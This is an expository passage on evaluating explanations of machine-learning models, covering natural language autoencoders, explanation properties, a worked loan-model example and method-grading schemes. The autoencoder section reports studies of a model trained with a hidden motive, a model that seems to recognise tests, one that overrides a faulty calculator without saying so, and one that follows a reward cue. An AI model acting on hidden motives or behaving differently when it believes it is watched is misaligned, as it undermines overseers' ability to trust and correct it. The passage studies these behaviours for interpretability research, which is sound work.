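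Two people also rated 150 explanations of Qwen-VL's decisions without looking at the references. CAuSE, the more faithful method, averaged slightly higher than imitation on how well its explanations justified the classifier's answer (2.49 versus 2.29 on a five-point scale), but lower on fluency (2.79 versus 3.09).

A weakness of the faithfulness score is that it checks the explainer's answer but not the reason given for it. In the storm example, the score can confirm that the explainer's "yes" follows the classifier's, but not that the lack of colour affected the classifier's answer. To find out, someone would have to show the classifier a colour version of the same photograph.

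### Turning internal activity into words

Natural language autoencoders don't ask a model to account for its answer. They translate the model's internal activity into text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced the method at Anthropic in May 2026. It works as follows:

1. Run the model on a text and record its internal activity h, a long list of numbers, at one word and one layer.
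2. Give h to a copy of the model, the verbalizer, which writes a short description z.
3. Give only the description to another copy, the reconstructor, which tries to rebuild h. Call the result R(z).
4. Train both copies to reduce the squared error ‖h − R(z)‖². The verbalizer learns by trial and error which descriptions lead to a good match.

The share of the variance that the descriptions recover is

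1 − E‖h − R(z)‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²,

where h̄ is the average activity. A score of 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and 1 is a perfect match. The autoencoders for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This objective doesn't require readable text. The two copies could develop a private code, and in early experiments some runs produced garbled text while the match improved. To prevent this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both copies on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. During the main training, they also penalised the verbalizer for moving too far from the word probabilities it had learned from those summaries. They checked for a hidden code by paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering their points and translating them into French. The match became only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

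The researchers tested whether the descriptions reveal anything that affects the model's behaviour by having Claude Opus 4.6 complete a rhyme. The first line is about a man who sees a carrot and has to "grab it", and the model normally ends the second line with "rabbit". The description of the model's activity at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in that description and changed related words to match, such as "carrot" to "cheese". They rebuilt the activity from the original and edited descriptions, then added the difference to the model's actual activity. About half the time, the model ended the second line with "mouse" or "house".

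This is good evidence that the state affects the choice of rhyme, but the translation is rough. Some of the new lines were odd, and when the researchers fully replaced the activity with the version rebuilt from the edited description, the rhyme didn't change. The same replacement did work on an older model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, at the layer where earlier research had located the planning.

Descriptions can also help people find out why a model misbehaves. In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an AI agent investigated a model that researchers had trained to have a hidden motive. The agent found the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts with the descriptions, and in less than 3% with other tools. Both rates are low, but the agent had no access to the training data that had created the motive.

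### Identifying a state and describing it

Šekrst and Geld object in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a description can lead to a perfect match and still be false. In their example, a description links a state to apologetic words such as "sorry" and adds that the state is the model's decision to break bad news gently. The reconstructor may need only the apologetic words to identify the state. If so, the score would be the same whether the claim about the decision was true, false or missing, even though a reader would take that claim as the explanation.

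The training results support this objection. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions often made false claims about the text the model was reading, for example by quoting sentences that weren't in it. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training even as the match improved. Removing a true claim from a description damaged the match more, on average, than removing a false one, but removing a false claim on the right subject damaged it more than removing an irrelevant one. Šekrst and Geld conclude that the score rewards closeness rather than truth. All of the claims in the experiment were about the input, so it didn't test any claim about what a state does.

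Fraser-Taliente and colleagues share much of this caution. They warn that the verbalizer might infer things that aren't in the activity it receives, and they recommend looking for recurring themes in the descriptions and confirming anything important by another method. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 a calculator that returned 492 when the right answer was 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer beforehand, and an attribution graph showed the same thing. In another case, an early version of the model sometimes replied in Russian to a question in English. The descriptions kept referring to the user's supposed first language, which led the researchers to suspect, and then find, faulty training data.

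These checks could have proved the descriptions wrong, so they are evidence. Šekrst and Geld reply that such checks are missing where people most want to use the method, such as finding out whether a model secretly believes it is being tested. Anthropic found signs of this belief in the descriptions for 26% of the problems in a programming test set, compared with less than 1% of real conversations. The signs became more common when researchers strengthened the model's internal representation of being tested, and tended to become less common when they made the test questions more realistic. But the same pattern would appear if the internal state represented only that a prompt looks artificial.

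Šekrst and Geld propose testing the doubtful part of a description by editing only that part. If the reconstructed activity doesn't change, its match with the original activity is not evidence for that part. If the reconstructed activity does change, researchers can add the difference to the model's activity, as they did with the rhyme, and see whether the behaviour changes as the edited description predicts.

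One of Anthropic's experiments comes close to this. A user asked for an odd number, but the instructions offered a reward for even numbers, and the model usually gave an even one. Changing "rewarded" to "penalised" in the description made the model give odd numbers more often. But Šekrst and Geld point out that adding the difference between the two versions might simply act like a new instruction. The result shows that the model can respond to the edited content, but not that the original state was a belief about rewards.

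Removing the state would avoid this problem because it adds no new content. Suppose the bank's language model refuses an applicant, and the description reads "the file mentions a past default, and the model is refusing because of it". Removing the state should make refusal less likely if the whole description is true, but should make no difference if the state only records the default and the refusal has another cause, such as the applicant's postcode. No change wouldn't prove the description wrong, however, because the model may also store the default elsewhere and refuse because of that copy.

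To find out whether a state represents a belief about being tested, researchers also need prompts that separate this belief from how artificial the request looks. They could compare natural-looking requests that the model has good reason to think are tests with clumsy requests that it has good reason to think are real. If the signs depend on what the model has been told and not on how the request looks, the description is probably right about the belief.

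## How to weigh the properties for a given purpose

An applicant, an auditor and an engineer may need different explanations of the same model. Many researchers therefore reject any fixed ranking of the properties and weigh them according to the explanation's purpose. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, write that whether a trade-off is acceptable "depends entirely on the downstream task". But they say an explanation meant to describe a model must usually at least be faithful to it. A possible exception is when a user only wants to know whether to rely on one particular answer.

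### Properties as a link between methods and tasks

People usually choose an explanation method by having users try several, such as LIME and SHAP, and seeing which helps most. This doesn't show why that method helped most, so the result may not carry over to another task. *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (Nofshin, Brown and colleagues, 2024) describes two research teams that got different results for "what if" questions about a model. One found LIME the most helpful method, while the other got better results with a method that shows typical examples.

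Subhash and colleagues suggest using properties to link methods to tasks by first working out which properties a task needs, then computing which methods have them, and only then running a study with people. For example, a heart patient who wants to lower their risk and a loan applicant who wants to be approved both need a short list of changes that each work, so a method that suits one task is worth trying for the other.

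Someone still has to find out which properties each task needs. Nofshin and colleagues studied this with invented medical data about aliens, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. They computed four kinds of explanation: one as faithful as possible, one short, one stable, and one both short and stable. Each of the 156 participants saw one kind and did one task. When the task was to tell whether a doctor had relied on a forbidden trait, the group given the most faithful explanations did better than each of the other three. The trait's effect was often small, so a less detailed explanation could easily lose it.

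Another task was to say whether a patient's risk score would rise or fall after one measurement changed. Stable explanations did best, but across all participants they clearly beat only the short ones. They clearly beat all three alternatives only among the better-scoring half of each group, about five people. The researchers made that comparison after seeing the scores. They had also chosen a risk score with a steady trend and small waves on top. Stable explanations captured the trend and ignored the waves, which suits questions about large changes but not tiny ones.

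Without such tests, it is easy to choose the wrong weights. Moshkovitz and colleagues suggest prioritizing stability in regulatory audits, but Nofshin and colleagues found that stable explanations were worse than faithful ones for detecting a forbidden trait. A regulator may reasonably want a method that gives the same result on every run, but a method that gives nearly the same explanation for every applicant can hide the few whom the model treats differently.

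### Computing an explanation from the weights

Tadesse and colleagues turn the chosen weights directly into an explanation. They write each property as a loss, a number that is lower when the explanation has more of that property. In the table, wₙ is the list of feature scores for input n, and ∇f(xₙ) is the model's gradient at that input.

| Property | Loss |
|---|---|
| Faithfulness | sum over inputs of ‖wₙ − ∇f(xₙ)‖² |
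| Stability | sum over pairs of inputs of ‖wₙ − wₘ‖² × how similar the inputs are |
| Smoothness | sum over pairs of features of (difference in their scores)² × how similar the features are |
| Complexity | sum of the absolute values of all the scores |

Smoothness means that similar features of one input, such as neighbouring pixels, get similar scores. The user multiplies each loss by a weight, and the computer finds the scores with the lowest total weighted loss.

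Suppose a credit-scoring model adds 10 points for an extra €100 of monthly income for one applicant, but only 2 points for a nearly identical applicant. We give faithfulness a weight of 1 and stability a weight of λ, and ignore the other two properties. If we count the pair once, with a similarity of 1, the best scores for the two applicants average 6 for any λ and differ by 8/(1 + 2λ).

| λ | Scores for income | Faithfulness loss | Stability loss |
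|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 and 2 | 0 | 64 |
| 0.5 | 8 and 4 | 8 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 7 and 5 | 18 | 4 |

The bank can now see how much error it introduces by giving the two applicants similar explanations. With λ at 0.5, the bank tells the first applicant 8 points instead of the true 10. If the model were linear, both applicants would have the same gradient, and stability would introduce no error.

Ready-made methods make this tradeoff hard to see. SmoothGrad, for example, lets the user set how much noise it averages over. When Tadesse and colleagues tested it on a function that adds up the cubes of its inputs, more noise made the explanation less faithful without making it more stable, as a user might have expected it to.

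An example with one input shows why. The gradient of x³ is 3x², and averaging it over noise with mean zero and variance σ² gives 3x² + 3σ². At x = 1 and x = 2, the true gradients are 3 and 12. If σ is 2, the averaged gradients are 15 and 24, so both are wrong by 12 and they are still 9 apart. But with the weighted losses, raising the weight on stability can never increase the stability loss.

The choice of weights can also change which feature ranks highest in an explanation. When Tadesse and colleagues explained a cubic function using trade-off weights of 0.1 and 0.9, the two explanations had the same top feature in only 78% of cases.

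This version of faithfulness compares scores with gradients, so it doesn't suit a model that outputs only yes or no. The stability loss makes each applicant's explanation depend on which other applicants are in the calculation. The researchers haven't yet made the method efficient for large inputs such as images.

### One loan model, three readers

The loan model requires a clean record and either a job or savings, and ignores the phone's brand. Here is what three people with different questions need from an explanation of it:

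| | Refused applicant | Auditor | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | What should I change? | Does the phone's brand ever matter? | Where does the model go wrong? |
| Scope | One case | All cases | Groups of cases, then the whole model |
| Tolerable length | A sentence or two | As long as necessary | Long, if it comes in parts |
| Costlier error | False alarm | Miss | Miss |
| Stability needed | Advice holds until the next application | Same result on every run, with no smoothing over exceptions | Same result on every run, until the model changes |
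| Explanation that fits | "Either a job or savings would be enough" | A test of the brand on every combination of facts | The full rule, with the error rate of each part |

Suppose the refused applicant has a clean record but no job or savings. If we compare them with someone who has a past default and no job or savings, all their Shapley scores are 0, because the model refuses both people. These scores are correct, short and stable, but they don't help the applicant as the sentence in the table does. The applicant may need a year to act on that sentence, so the bank should also say how long the advice will hold, or promise to honour it if the model changes.

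The auditor can settle the question about two phone brands by running the model on all eight combinations of the other facts with each brand, which takes 16 runs. Suppose the bank secretly approves people with a clean record and savings but no job only if they own brand A. The brand matters in just one of the eight combinations, so a short explanation might leave it out, but the 16 runs would reveal it. With thirty other yes-or-no facts, the same test would take over two billion runs, so the auditor would have to search where bias is most likely and report what the search didn't cover.

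An employee checking a single application needs to know whether the model used gender in that decision, which is a narrower question than the auditor's. As Nofshin and colleagues point out, it doesn't help this employee to hear that the model rarely uses gender.

The developer also needs to know whether the borrowers repaid their loans. If people with savings but no job mostly fail to repay, the fault is in the part of the rule that accepts savings instead of a job. The advice to the applicant and the auditor's finding about phones would both be true, but neither would reveal this fault. The developer can tolerate some false leads, because rerunning the model is easy.

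### Grading a method or recording its properties

Someone choosing an explanation method also needs to know how good the evidence for it is. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (Sanchez and Yu, 2026) proposes grading methods on five tiers, whose initials spell TRUST, with later tiers requiring stronger independent evidence.

1. Task-aligned foundations: the model predicts well, including for important subgroups, and the interpretation is faithful and relevant to particular people. These are the three requirements of Murdoch and colleagues, a group that included Yu.
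2. Rigorous epistemic grounding: independent experts check the results, ideally without knowing which ones the method favoured. The number of results has to be small enough for them to review.
3. Unifying semantic understanding: similar inputs give similar interpretations, and readers from different fields understand the words in the same way. "Bias", for example, can mean a systematic error to a statistician and discrimination to a regulator.
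4. Scope transferability: the method works on dozens of varied datasets, and on artificial data whose true structure is known.
5. Targeted prospective validation: the interpretation suggests a new experiment or intervention, and the outcome confirms it.

Their main example is iterative random forests, a method for finding features that act together, such as pairs of genes. It trains a series of random forests, each favouring the features that were important in the previous one. It identifies features that appear on the same path through a tree, and keeps the combinations that recur when it repeats the process on resampled data.

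Sanchez and Yu grade the method "robust" on the first, third and fifth tiers and "partial" on the other two. In a study of an inherited heart disease, biologists blindly reviewed its suggestions alongside random and middle-ranked combinations. Laboratory experiments later confirmed four of its five suggestions. But the method had over a billion possible combinations to search, and very large pools of candidates can still overwhelm the experts. The evidence that it transfers comes from only three biological problems.

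Sanchez and Yu also count a study of fruit-fly embryos towards the fifth tier. Published experiments supported 16 of the 20 pairs that the method ranked highest. This is good evidence but not a prospective test, because the results were already in the literature. The only prospective test left is the five suggestions about heart disease. Four succeeded, so the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to nearly 100%. Experience developing iterative random forests also inspired the framework, and Yu co-wrote the papers behind all four methods that it grades. Other researchers would need to apply the tiers before the grades could count as independent evidence.

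A method can do well on the last tier without fully meeting the first. Generative causal testing uses a language model to describe what a brain region responds to, then tests the description by playing new stories to people in a scanner. Sanchez and Yu grade it "partial" on the first four tiers and "robust" on the fifth. The description may oversimplify the model that predicts brain activity, but a neuroscientist mainly wants to know about the brain, and the scans test the description against the brain directly. An auditor couldn't accept the same weakness, because the audit is about the model itself.

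*Explainability Fact Sheets* (Sokol and Flach, 2019) lists 36 requirements for describing an explanation method and leaves the grading to the reader. The requirements cover what the method applies to, how people use it, how usable its explanations are, what risks it creates, and how researchers have validated it. Anyone who knows the method can fill in a sheet, using words where there is no number. Sokol and Flach say the importance of each requirement often depends on the application, so each sheet has to state the method's intended audience and function.

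The sheets also record conflicts that a single grade could hide. Telling an applicant exactly how much more income they need is useful, but it also reveals a threshold in the model. With enough such explanations, someone could copy the model or learn to game it. Sokol and Flach suggest a bank could say "slightly more" instead, which protects the model but makes the advice harder to follow.

A reader needs some expertise to weigh 36 entries. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 people who had used explanation methods, and 44.1% said they didn't know how to check an explanation's quality. When choosing a method, 52.9% had considered how easy it was to use, and only 29.4% had considered whether rigorous research supported it. Grades would be easier for these people to use, but would leave them relying on someone else's choice of what matters.

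### Choosing the flattering explanation

If developers can choose the weights, they can choose ones that make the model look good. In the example of the bank that secretly uses the phone's brand, suppose all 16 combinations of facts are equally common. The exact rule needs four conditions. The rule "approve anyone with no past default and a job" leaves out the phone's brand and needs only two, yet it matches the model on 15 of the 16 combinations.

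Suppose the bank must publish the rule with the lowest penalty, defined as the rule's percentage of disagreements plus a fixed number of points for each condition. Setting that number at 5 sounds as reasonable as setting it at 2, but the choice determines which rule the bank publishes. At 5 points, the exact rule's penalty is 20 and the short rule's is 6.25 + 10 = 16.25, so the bank publishes the short rule and nobody learns about the phones. At 2 points, the exact rule's penalty is 8 and the short rule's is 10.25, so the bank has to publish the exact rule, which discloses the phones.

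One reply is to fix the purpose before computing an explanation. Moshkovitz and colleagues offer a checklist for research papers that starts with a precise objective, tied to a use and a group of users, followed by claims that an experiment could refute. If the stated purpose were to find any use of the phone's brand, the bank couldn't justify leaving the brand out for brevity. But a bank that sets its own purpose can say that it only wants to inform customers, so for an audit someone else has to set the purpose.

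The bank could also be required to report every property. From the short rule's agreement of 93.75%, an auditor could tell that something was missing, but not what. Publishing the best rule at several charges would reveal more, because the phone's brand appears in the rule once the charge falls below about 3 points. Subhash and colleagues cite a similar proposal by Gilpin and colleagues to judge explanations along the whole curve from the most faithful to the simplest.

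The most direct check is to test explanations on the task itself. If we gave people the short rule and asked whether the model uses the phone's brand, they would wrongly say no. Nobody knows the right answer for a real bank's model, so researchers would have to build test models with a planted forbidden feature. Moshkovitz and colleagues recommend treating the value of stability or brevity as a hypothesis to test for each task. Once researchers have shown that a formula predicts how well people do on the task, they can use it instead of testing people.

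Such tests are still rare. Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model to survey 617 papers on explainability from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. They found that 56% claimed to test faithfulness and 11% included a study with users.

Even a good test can fail if the developer controls the inputs. LIME and SHAP rely on altered inputs, and Subhash and colleagues describe attacks that use particular alterations to make both methods miss many important features. An auditor therefore has to choose the inputs, which requires access to the bank's model as well as its explanation.
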